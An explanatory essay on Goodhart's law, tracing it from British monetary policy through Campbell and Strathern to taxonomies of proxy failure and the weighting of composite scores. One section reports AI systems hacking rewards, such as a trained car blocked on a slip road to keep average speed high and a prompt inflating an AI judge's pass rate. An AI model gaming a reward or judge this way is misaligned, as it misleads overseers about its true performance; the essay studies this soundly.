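# Goodhart's law and composite scores for friendship, trust and influence

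## Goodhart's law and why social goals need proxies

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people try to raise it. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new city wants closer friendships. Closeness is hard to measure, so she counts the people she is in touch with each week. This seems sensible because people with close friends tend to be in touch with a fair number of others. Her count rises from eight in January to forty in June, because a ten-second birthday message adds as much to it as an evening with an old friend. She now spends fewer evenings with friends, partly because the messages take up time, and she has no more people to call in a crisis than she had in January.

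Closer friendship is her *goal*, the thing she really wants; formulas write it as *G*. The weekly count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that she uses in place of the goal, and its symbol is *M*. She might notice the trouble and add other proxies, say the hours she spends with people face to face and the number of people who have asked her for help, and then combine all of them into a single number. That number is a *composite score*, and each proxy in it is a *component*. Most composite scores are weighted sums:

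*S* = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + *w*₃*M*₃

Each weight *w* is the amount that one more unit of a component adds to the score. Choosing the weights creates further problems.

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard a person, an organisation or an algorithm selects or acts to raise a measure. A rule of forty contacts a week, with a forfeit for missing it, puts much more pressure on the count than glancing at it once a month. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when such pressure weakens or reverses the link between *M* and *G*. The narrower term *gaming* means raising a measure on purpose by means that do not serve the goal. The woman in the example was not gaming her count, because she thought the messages were helping.

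### The money supply

The law comes from British monetary policy. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England as an economist in 1968, when it limited borrowing by capping how much banks could lend. The Bank disliked the caps and would have preferred to rely on interest rates. Whether interest rates would be enough depended on whether anyone could predict how much money people would want to hold, given their incomes, prices and the rate of interest. Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett estimated this relationship in 1970. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that it looked "econometrically quite stable" for both narrow money (roughly, cash and current accounts) and broad money, which also includes deposits that earn interest. The Bank preferred broad money as its main gauge.

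It then used the finding as one argument for dropping the ceilings. If the equation held and higher interest rates reduced the demand for money, the authorities could control the money supply through interest rates alone. A 1971 reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished the ceilings, along with the cartel through which the large banks had fixed their rates. Within about two years, the equation for broad money had failed.

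Economists at the Bank measured the failure soon afterwards. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche (1974) fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the autumn of 1971 and used them to predict the next ten quarters. Broad money grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten. In eight, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance in only about one quarter in twenty. The error for companies' holdings passed 11% in the third quarter of 1973. For narrow money, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error in only two quarters.

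The old data could not have revealed the reason. Goodhart (2014) explained in *Competition and Credit Control* that the gap between banks' loan and deposit rates had stayed constant throughout the cartel period, so no equation could pick up its effect. After the reform, banks bid against one another for deposits and the gap shrank. At times it turned negative, and a company could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money at another and keep the difference. Each round trip added to broad money without anybody buying anything. Over six months of 1973, broad money grew at an annual rate of almost 30%, and Goodhart still holds that much of the rise was artificial and meant little for the real economy.

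This evidence for a law is untidy, because critics at the time blamed lax policy, and Goodhart accepts that policy was far too weak and that the boom was real. Inflation later peaked above 25%. But he was struck that, while equations of this type performed badly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, the worst breakdown almost always came in the measure that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. In Britain, narrow money, which the Bank had not picked, stayed close to its expected path. Goodhart had recommended concentrating on narrow money in February 1971, warning that the broad measure would be misleading after the reform.

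Goodhart made the point in a footnote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the law's first mention to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984). The best-known version is "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Forty years later, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart (2015) called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He compared it with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that a new policy changes the behaviour of the people subject to it, so relationships in the old data stop holding. Goodhart considers his version somewhat more general because it also covers the authorities. Once they have announced a target, they want to show success and may adjust their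 own conduct or overlook other people's manipulation to get it.

A later episode shows the proxy and the goal diverging more clearly, because by then broad money was an official target. The Conservative government elected in 1979 made it central to its strategy against inflation, although the Bank warned that the relationship between broad money and incomes was not reliable enough for this. A scheme nicknamed "the corset" had penalised banks for taking on too many interest-bearing deposits, and they had responded by moving business into channels that the statistics did not cover. When the scheme ended in the summer of 1980, that business quickly returned. Broad money rose by nearly 5% in a single month, more than double the Bank's forecast, and kept growing fast. Judged by the target alone, the policy would have appeared to be failing, but Goodhart recalls that incomes did not surge afterwards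 and that inflation fell at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted.

### Campbell's law and Strathern's sentence

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, arrived at a related idea from public administration. Versions of it date from 1969, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noting the problem first and Goodhart with noting it independently. According to Campbell's law, the more that decisions rest on a quantitative social indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

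Campbell took one of his examples from American police departments, which their superiors judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some departments didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. Others did something worse. They let a burglar caught in the act get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. This raised the share of crimes solved, but it also meant that the courts punished people less the more crimes they admitted. Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but the anecdotes suggest that judging people by a measure can damage the work being measured as well as the statistic, a harm that Goodhart's footnote leaves out.

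The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that the remark concerned examinations. Strathern's example was the upper-second-class degree, which became less useful for telling students apart as more people came to expect every student to get one.

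The three statements make different claims, though people treat them as interchangeable. A shop's star rating, for example, can serve as a proxy for whether customers can trust it. Goodhart's claim would be that ratings correlated with honest dealing until shops began to manage them. That can happen without misconduct; the British banks of 1972 were competing for deposits, as the reform had encouraged them to do. Campbell's claim would be that the pressure damages the trade itself, as when staff pursue five-star reviews and neglect customers who have complaints. Strathern's would be that the ratings stop helping anyone choose, because every shop has 4.8 stars. This could happen even if the rating had succeeded as a target and made every shop more honest.

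The difference matters for remedies because a better measure may repair a broken statistical relationship, but it will not undo damage to the thing measured. In a short 2026 note, *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, alexwlchan quotes a view that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures into four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and suggest that wide use has perhaps left the term ambiguous.

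### Why social goals are harder to measure than steel

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that any metric is only a proxy for what its user cares about. Clicks stand in for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. In one of their examples, researchers looked for the items in patients' records that best predicted a future stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among them. None of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with a billing code for stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care. The proxy was inaccurate even though nobody had tried to raise it.

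Measures of physical output can be gamed too. When Soviet planners rewarded nail factories by weight, the factories made the heaviest nails they could, and when planners rewarded the number of nails, the factories made the smallest. But a builder can see that such a nail is useless, and a steelworks can weigh its output. Nobody can inspect or weigh friendship, trust or influence in this way, and the reasons go beyond the usual difficulty of collecting data.

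Social goals depend on more than one person. A steelworks can produce a tonne of steel whatever anyone thinks of it, but nobody can produce a friendship alone. But the proxies that are easiest to collect are usually ones that one person can raise alone, such as messages sent, invitations issued or names in an address book. The woman in the opening example had full control over her count but at most half the control over each friendship.

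Much of the goal also cannot be recorded directly. Trust is partly an expectation in someone else's mind, and a customer who has stopped trusting a firm may keep buying from it for years because switching is a nuisance. Influence is even harder to record because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. A committee member who always works out which way the majority is leaning and votes with it will be on the winning side every time, but she has no influence if every decision would have been the same without her. A stroke is an event in the body that a doctor can usually confirm with a scan, whereas nobody can observe how the committee would have voted in her absence.

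Friendship, trust and influence also each cover several things. Friendship includes affection, time together, confiding and help in trouble. Two people may see each other every week at football and never discuss anything that matters, while a friend abroad whom one calls twice a year would get on a plane if asked. Trust can mean that others rely on a person, that the person relies on others, or that the person is disposed to honour trust and so deserves it, which is called *trustworthiness*. People rely on a good swindler who doesn't deserve it. Influence over what a committee discusses differs from influence over how it votes. These things often go together, so one of them can serve as a rough proxy for the rest, but pressure on that one is liable to weaken its connection to the others. A composite score can give each part its own component, but somebody must still decide how much weight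 each component gets.

### Measuring to learn and measuring to a target

Counting is still useful. A man who sees from his calendar in December that he hasn't met his oldest friend since March has learned something from a crude number, and can ring the friend. If he instead resolves to log fifty meetings next year, the count becomes a target, and he will fill the calendar by having coffee with whoever is nearest. The Manheim paper opens with these two uses, measuring systems and motivating behaviour. A measure used for learning only has to track the goal under current conditions, while a target has to keep tracking it after people have found the easiest ways to raise the number.

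Campbell made the same distinction for school tests. He thought they might well be valuable indicators of achievement when teachers were teaching normally, aiming at general competence. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for payment that depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific questions on the final test, and defended themselves by pointing out that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that test.

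Thomas and Uminsky, drawing on earlier research, describe how English hospitals in the 2000s responded to heavy pressure to meet targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, some left patients queuing in ambulances, and some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Patients can misremember a wait, so the true figure is uncertain, but the survey gave reason to doubt the official one. It served as a *held-out measure*, a measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for raising.

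Using a measure to learn and using it as a target differ in degree. After his equation failed, Goodhart would not support rigid rules that tied policy to a monetary target, but he saw a use for a published forecast of how money ought to grow if the government's plans for incomes worked out. Such a forecast informs people, but it also puts some pressure on officials, because missing it embarrasses them. A private tally of friends can put similar pressure on someone who feels ashamed when it drops.

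Machine learning is the extreme case. To train a neural network, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's internal settings to reduce it. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in deep learning the measure is the target by definition. Developers can keep other measures out of training and use them only for monitoring, but any measure included in the loss is under pressure to be optimized from the first step.

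## How optimising one measure separates it from its goal

Suppose the woman from the opening example stops counting her own contacts and uses other people's counts to find friends. She joins a club with several hundred members, ranks them by how many people each is in touch with, and invites those at the top to dinner. People who are good at friendship tend to know more people, so the ranking gives her some information. Here *G* is how good a friend a member would be to her, and *M* is the member's count. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant, distinguish four ways in which such a ranking can fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

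### Selecting for error as well as friendship

A member's count reflects friendship plus a good deal else, such as a job that involves meeting people or a large family. Call all of this the error, so that *M* = *G* + error, and set the scale so that the average member has 0 on each. Suppose also that *G* and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). The expected value of *G* for a member with a given score is then

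E[*G* | *M*] = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, a score of 3 predicts a *G* of 1.5, because on average half of a high score is error. If the error's variance is 4, the same score predicts only 0.6. This is the *regressional* effect: anyone who selects for a high score also selects for a high error, so the goal falls short of the score.

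The goal still rises with the score, however. With both variances at 1, a score of 4 predicts a *G* of 2, compared with 1.5 for a score of 3. If she invites the top tenth of members by score, their average *G* is about 1.24, and if she invites only the top hundredth, it is about 1.88. Ranking members by *G* itself would raise that last figure to 2.67, but even with the error, being choosier never lowers the average *G* she can expect.

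The correlation between count and goal still falls, from 0.71 across the whole club to about 0.30 within the top 1%, where the counts are all high and differ little. Someone who studied only her dinner guests might conclude that the count was nearly useless, even though it had worked well for choosing them.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the effect is not Goodhart's law, because the measure was imperfect to begin with and is no worse at the top of its range. That objection seems fair if the aim is only to choose guests, but less so if she reads the scores as forecasts, since she will expect a 3 and get a 1.5.

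### When very large errors are common

Most people keep up with a few dozen others, while a few have many thousands of contacts in their address books, so contact counts do not follow a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation *M* = *G* + error and vary the shape of the error's distribution. Its tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rare, matters most. Large errors become rare very fast in a normal distribution but slowly in a power-law distribution, which is said to have a heavy tail.

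In several cases, the goal, *G*, lies between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a tail of intermediate weight, raising the cut-off increases *G* up to a point and then has no further effect. If the error follows a power law, *G* rises, then falls sharply, and ends at the average for people in general. Along the way, the correlation between the measure and the goal turns negative among high scorers.

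This happens because large power-law errors tend to be well above the size needed to pass the cut-off. Suppose the probability density of an error of size *x* is proportional to *x*⁻³·⁵. Errors above some large *x* then average *x* + *x*/1.5. Suppose also that members need a score of 10 to be invited. A member with a *G* of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those who pass have an average score of 16. A member with a *G* of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and those who pass have an average score of 16.7. Among the people invited, the worse friends therefore have higher scores on average. At very high cut-offs, passing depends almost entirely on the error, so it provides almost no information about *G*.

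A high correlation in the whole population gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest safe share is the top 49%, and with 0.99 it is the top 14%. Taking the top 1% safely would need a correlation of 0.99995. This rule is only a rough warning. In one of their results, where the goal also had a power-law tail, following the rule would have meant stopping at the top 1 in 256, but the strong effect appeared only at around 1 in 4 million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1, and extreme selection works very well.

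This assumes that error and goal are independent, which is doubtful for contacts, because someone who keeps up with 5,000 people has little time for any of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal as the cut-off rises. In the benign case, the correlation shrinks to zero but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. By these definitions, the power-law example above is weak because the goal returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang called it strong.

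When goal and error are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that dependence between them changes the rates but leaves the outcome benign, provided the goal varies more than the error. In their heavy-tailed example, however, the people with the lowest *G* tend to have the largest errors, and the expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/*m*ᵇ⁻¹, where *m* is the cut-off and *b* is larger for lighter tails. Doubling the cut-off cuts the expected goal to a quarter if *b* = 3 and to an eighth if *b* = 4. A lighter tail therefore makes the outcome worse, the opposite of what happens under independence. So the woman needs to know who has the inflated counts as well as how inflated they are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme case in which the error is largest among the worst options and the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages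 zero at every level of *G*.

These are theorems about assumed distributions. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how often measures in actual use have heavy tails.

### Extreme counts, raised counts and rivals

Error can ruin a ranking even if the relationship between score and goal is the same across the whole range. In the *extremal* effect, selecting for high scores reaches a range where that relationship is different. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In the first, the fitted model is too simple. Suppose a person with *M* contacts has *M*/10 − *M*²/2000 close friends. People with 10, 20 and 40 contacts then have about 1, 1.8 and 3.2 close friends, which is nearly a straight line, but the number peaks at 5 for 100 contacts and falls to zero at 200. In the second, the model is right for the observed range, but a different process operates beyond it. People with 40 contacts may be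 sociable, while those with 4,000 may be recruiters who need the list for work.

The *causal* effect arises when someone acts to raise the measure instead of choosing among people who already differ on it. Suppose the woman notices that well-connected members have more friends and sets out to raise her own count. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which the link can then fail:

- She acts on a shared cause. She joins a choir, which brings her both contacts and friends. This helps, but once everyone in the club has done the same, the differences that remain in their counts say less about who has friends.
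- She acts on an intermediate step. Members with close friends get invited to parties and meet people there. If she goes to every party she can find, her count rises without the friendships that usually lead to the invitations.
- She changes the measure directly, for instance by adding names to her address book.

Only the choir helps her make friends. The causal effect can also occur without any mistake about how the world works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an engineer who understands the wind perfectly and builds so many windmills in one place that they slow it down.

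In the *adversarial* effect, other people with goals of their own respond to the measure. If people learn that the best-connected members get invited to dinner, an insurance salesman can enlarge his contact list to meet the other guests. The inflated part of a contact count was unrelated to selling insurance until counts were used to choose guests, but now the two are linked. Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives as a separate branch, which they name after the cobra effect. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, if the club gave a prize for the longest contact list, members could swap lists to lengthen their own.

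*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad and notes that it is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal effects are defined statistically. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is also one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination. On that view, the salesman is deliberately producing an ordinary extremal or causal effect. The distinction still matters in practice because the salesman will adapt if she changes her measure, but a recruiter who has never heard of the dinners will not.

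### What happens when machines do the optimising

A computer can optimise a measure much harder than a person can. The standard demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used language models of the GPT-3 generation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper examines how the quality of the answers changes as that score rises.

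Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantity they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Both ways, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

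best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

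Gao and colleagues note that independent normal error could not have produced this curve, because with such error the goal always rises with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer ever longer ones. They did not expect adversarial effects, because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. The experiment could not show any gap between what people choose in comparisons and what they really want, because the gold model was itself a stand-in.

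A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain. Some newer reward models reason in writing before they give a score. They do better on validation tests than models that answer at once, but their advantage shrinks, and often reverses, when developers train a language model against them. Developers who choose a proxy by its accuracy on validation tests can therefore pick the wrong one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a system can move from its starting point given the supply of comparison data behind its proxy.

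In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied *reward hacking*, in which an AI system raises its reward in ways that do not serve the goal it was meant to represent. They built nine flawed proxies for tasks in four simulated environments and trained systems of increasing capability on them. With five of the proxies, more capable systems did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In one task, the system controlled a car joining a motorway. The true objective included short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept average speed high because the many cars on the motorway could keep moving fast, but left the car's passengers stuck.

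In one environment, proxy and true reward were negatively correlated, so checking the correlation might have caught the problem. In the others they were positively correlated, often strongly, and hacking occurred anyway. One system set restrictions during a simulated epidemic, with a proxy that covered health and the economy but left out political damage. The larger network imposed restrictions before signs of infection were visible, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low but caused political damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a correlation offers little assurance because it describes outcomes already observed, whereas optimisation depends on what would follow from each policy the system might adopt.

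Four of the nine proxies did not cause this harm. In the video game Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded a pilot for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true objective was the game score. More capable pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both the proxy and the score rose.

### The shape of the curve

Commenters on the forum post *Constructing Goodhart* worked out a simple model. Let *x* be the breadth of the woman's social life and *y* its depth, and let her goal be to maximise *x* + *y*. Her time and energy are limited, so *x*² + *y*² cannot exceed 2. She can measure only breadth.

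Even with the same goal and proxy, how the total changes depends on where she starts. Suppose she starts with 0.5 of each, a total of 1. At first she has time to spare, so she can add breadth without giving up depth until she reaches the limit at *x* = 1.32, where the total is 1.82. After that, she can add breadth only by giving up depth. When breadth reaches its maximum of 1.41, she has no depth left and the total has fallen to 1.41. The total would have risen all the way to 1.41 if she had started from nothing, and fallen from the first step if she had started at the best point, with 1 of each.

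*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) generalises this picture. It represents each policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, as a point recording how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy from inside the solid raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. A larger angle or more optimisation pressure makes this more likely.

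"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes experiments in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. As optimisation of a proxy reward increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, which the paper describes as "common (albeit not universal)". The figure depends on the worlds chosen, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens in companies or friendships.

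The geometry also gives a rule for *early stopping*. Suppose the proxy is scaled to length 1 and the developer knows that the angle is at most θ. Training should then stop once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. When the woman reaches the limit, each further unit of movement would add only 0.35 to breadth, so she stops there, at the highest total on her path.

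Early stopping prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops once any true reward within the permitted angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If depth had mattered only a fifth as much as breadth, the woman would have stopped slightly too soon. The developer also needs a trustworthy bound on the angle, and if the true angle is larger, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a drop is essential. A related remedy is to limit how far a system may depart from a baseline policy.

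Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse best-of-*n* and similar methods under conditions where the true reward can change direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can therefore rise throughout, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall throughout. They also tested a proxy that was correct except among the highest-scoring answers. Even when the errors were confined to the top 5% of 60,000 answers, once *n* reached about 50, choosing less greedily gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the highest-scoring answer.

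The goal may have more than one turning point under other conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated that with log-normally distributed errors, which have a fairly heavy tail, the goal would rise, fall and then rise above its first peak. They warn that this numerical result may not be reliable.

A proxy can also be wrong without doing any damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so more selection cannot lower the expected quality. Wahi also reports a case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so monitoring for a fall in quality would not have revealed the problem.

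### When optimising a proxy is safe, harmless or harmful

Optimising a proxy is safe if it ranks the available options in the same order as the goal, or if its errors are independent of the goal and have light tails. It is also safe for choices that affect the goal only through the proxy. *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the Soviet nail factories. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to run, because extra machines make more of the same nails, but a bad guide to which mould to use, because the mould also determines their size. Likewise, the woman can reasonably use the number of people she would meet to choose between two clubs that differ only in size, but that number is a poor guide to how to spend her evenings.

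If the pressure raises only the error, it is wasted but harmless. Adding names to an address book takes almost no effort and leaves existing friendships as they were, but she loses the information the count used to provide.

Harm becomes likely when the proxy competes with something unmeasured for a limited resource and there is no slack. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that most real organisations are already in this position, because people quickly make any improvement that has no downside. Improving one measure then has to make something else worse. The trade may still help at first, as when a factory that makes too few nails because it spends too long perfecting them starts to aim for quantity. The argument is plausible, but the post offers no data on how many organisations are like this. Harm is also likely when the measure is most wrong about the worst options, or when other people can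 profit by inflating it.

A proxy that helps a weak optimiser can mislead a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that if a proxy carries too little information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable AI agent that maximises it does worse than one that ignores it. But however little information proxies are allowed to carry, at least one still improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

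*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the pressures and interventions it will guide. For the woman at the club, that means having dinner with a few people from the very top of her list before inviting the rest.

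## How several measures become one score, and what that changes

The woman at the club could rank members by a composite score instead of by contact counts. To build one, she has to choose components, put them on one scale, weight them and combine them. At each step she has to judge what makes a good friend, which she cannot work out from the arithmetic alone.

### Building the score

She chooses three components: contacts, the number of evenings a month a member spends with other people, and a trust rating given by fellow members. Her list leaves out whether someone has ever helped a friend move house, so in effect she has decided that this counts for nothing. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) makes the same point about the Human Development Index, the United Nations' score for countries. Its supporters wanted a better measure of progress than income per head,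 so they combined income with education and life expectancy. Choosing those three and treating them as equally important were both value judgments.

Her components also come in different units. Contacts run from 0 to 4,000 and ratings from 1 to 5, so if she simply added them up, the ratings would hardly affect the ranking. Two rescalings are common:

min-max: *x* = (*X* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

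standardised: *x* = (*X* − mean) / standard deviation

Min-max scaling puts every component between 0 and 1. But if one recruiter has 4,000 contacts, a member with 40 gets 0.01 and a member with 20 gets 0.005, so contacts barely affect how ordinary members compare. Standardising gives every component the same spread, but it can also work badly when a few values are extreme. Standardised scores are also hard to compare between years. If a member sees as many people as last year but everyone else has become more sociable, her score will fall, and there is no statistical way to decide whether it should.

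In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the exchange rate between their components. If evenings have a weight of 2 and trust ratings a weight of 1, a member can make up for losing one rescaled unit on evenings by gaining two on trust. Designers sometimes set the weights by giving experts 100 tokens to divide among the components. Others use principal component analysis, a statistical method that can choose the weights to make the scores vary as much as possible. Those weights are hard to explain because they reflect patterns in the data rather than anyone's view of what matters.

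Adding the components lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another, so a member with a very large address book and a very low trust rating can outrank someone with decent scores on all three. The Human Development Index allowed this until 2010, when it switched to a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of its three components. A very low value on one component now pulls down the whole score.

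### Stated weights and actual effects

People tend to read a component's weight as how much that component matters. Paruolo and colleagues tested this by estimating what fraction of a score's variance would disappear, on average, if one component were the same for everyone. When the component and the score are linearly related, that fraction is the square of their correlation.

They illustrate the problem with a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. The squared correlation with the score is then 0.78 for publications and 0.11 for each of the others, so the dean is in practice ranking people mainly by publications. Standardising the measures removes this imbalance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, the squared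 correlation with the score becomes 0.66 for each of them and 0.23 for publications, because the score counts what teaching and administration have in common twice.

In published indices, too, a component's weight can differ greatly from its influence on the score. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 11% and income 33%, yet holding either constant would have cut the variance in scores by more than 80%. The components were so strongly correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but holding one constant would have cut the variance by about two thirds, while holding the other constant would have cut it by less than a tenth. Changing the weights often cannot fix this. Paruolo and colleagues tried it for five indices, and in four of them the components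 could have their stated importance only if at least one had a negative weight, which means that a country's score would fall when it improved on something desirable.

This finding is about ranking. Someone who wants to raise her own score cares instead about how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another, and the stated weights describe that correctly.

Developers who train AI systems on several rewards at once face the dean's problem too. They often standardise each reward and add the results using fixed weights. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when rewards are correlated, the weights that training actually applies differ from the chosen ones, because adding the rewards counts their shared variation once for each reward that contains it. The paper's correction removes the correlation before adding the rewards. With the correction, accuracy on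 held-out problems was slightly lower for three rewards, a difference that could be chance, and 0.03 lower for four. Applying the chosen weights accurately does not help much if other weights would have worked better.

### What averaging gains

The statistical case for a composite is that errors partly cancel. Suppose each of *k* components equals the goal plus an error with variance *s*², and every pair of errors has correlation *r*. The error in their average then has variance

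*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*)

With four components and uncorrelated errors, the variance is 0.25*s*². If the correlation between errors, *r*, is 0.5, the variance is 0.625*s*², and it never falls below *r* *s*², half the original variance, however many components she adds. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on the accuracy of combined AI models, which levels off as correlated models are added.

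In the club, where goal and error both had a variance of 1, choosing the top 1% of members by one measure gave an average *G* of 1.88. Averaging four such measures with *r* = 0.5 raises this to 2.09. Adding more such measures could raise it to at most 2.18, so four provide about 70% of the possible gain.

The errors in these measures are likely to be somewhat correlated, because outgoing people have many contacts, go out in the evenings and charm whoever rates them, whether or not they are good friends. Adding a measure with a different weakness, such as help with moving house, would therefore improve the score more than adding another count of social activity.

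Combining measures can also make it less rewarding to optimise only one of them. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training text-to-speech systems, found that training on a single reward often raised that reward at the expense of other qualities, so it combined several. The averaging formula doesn't account for this benefit or its limits, because it describes errors before anyone responds to the score.

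### Thirty hours to spend

Suppose the woman wants to raise her own score. She has thirty hours a month, and each hour adds 4 points if she spends it on contacts, 2 on meetings and 1 on improving her trust ratings. She starts each month at zero. She could also spend time with an old friend who is going through a divorce, but that would add nothing to any component.

| Hours on contacts, meetings, ratings | Hours with the old friend | Sum | Geometric mean |
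|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 70 | 20 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 63 | 18 |

To maximise the sum, she puts every hour into contacts. Changing the weights doesn't give her a reason to divide her time. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, an hour is worth 4 points wherever she spends it, so every split gives the same total. If the weight on contacts rises to 1.1, she again puts all thirty hours into contacts. When each hour spent on a measure adds the same number of points, the highest total almost always comes from putting all the hours into one measure.

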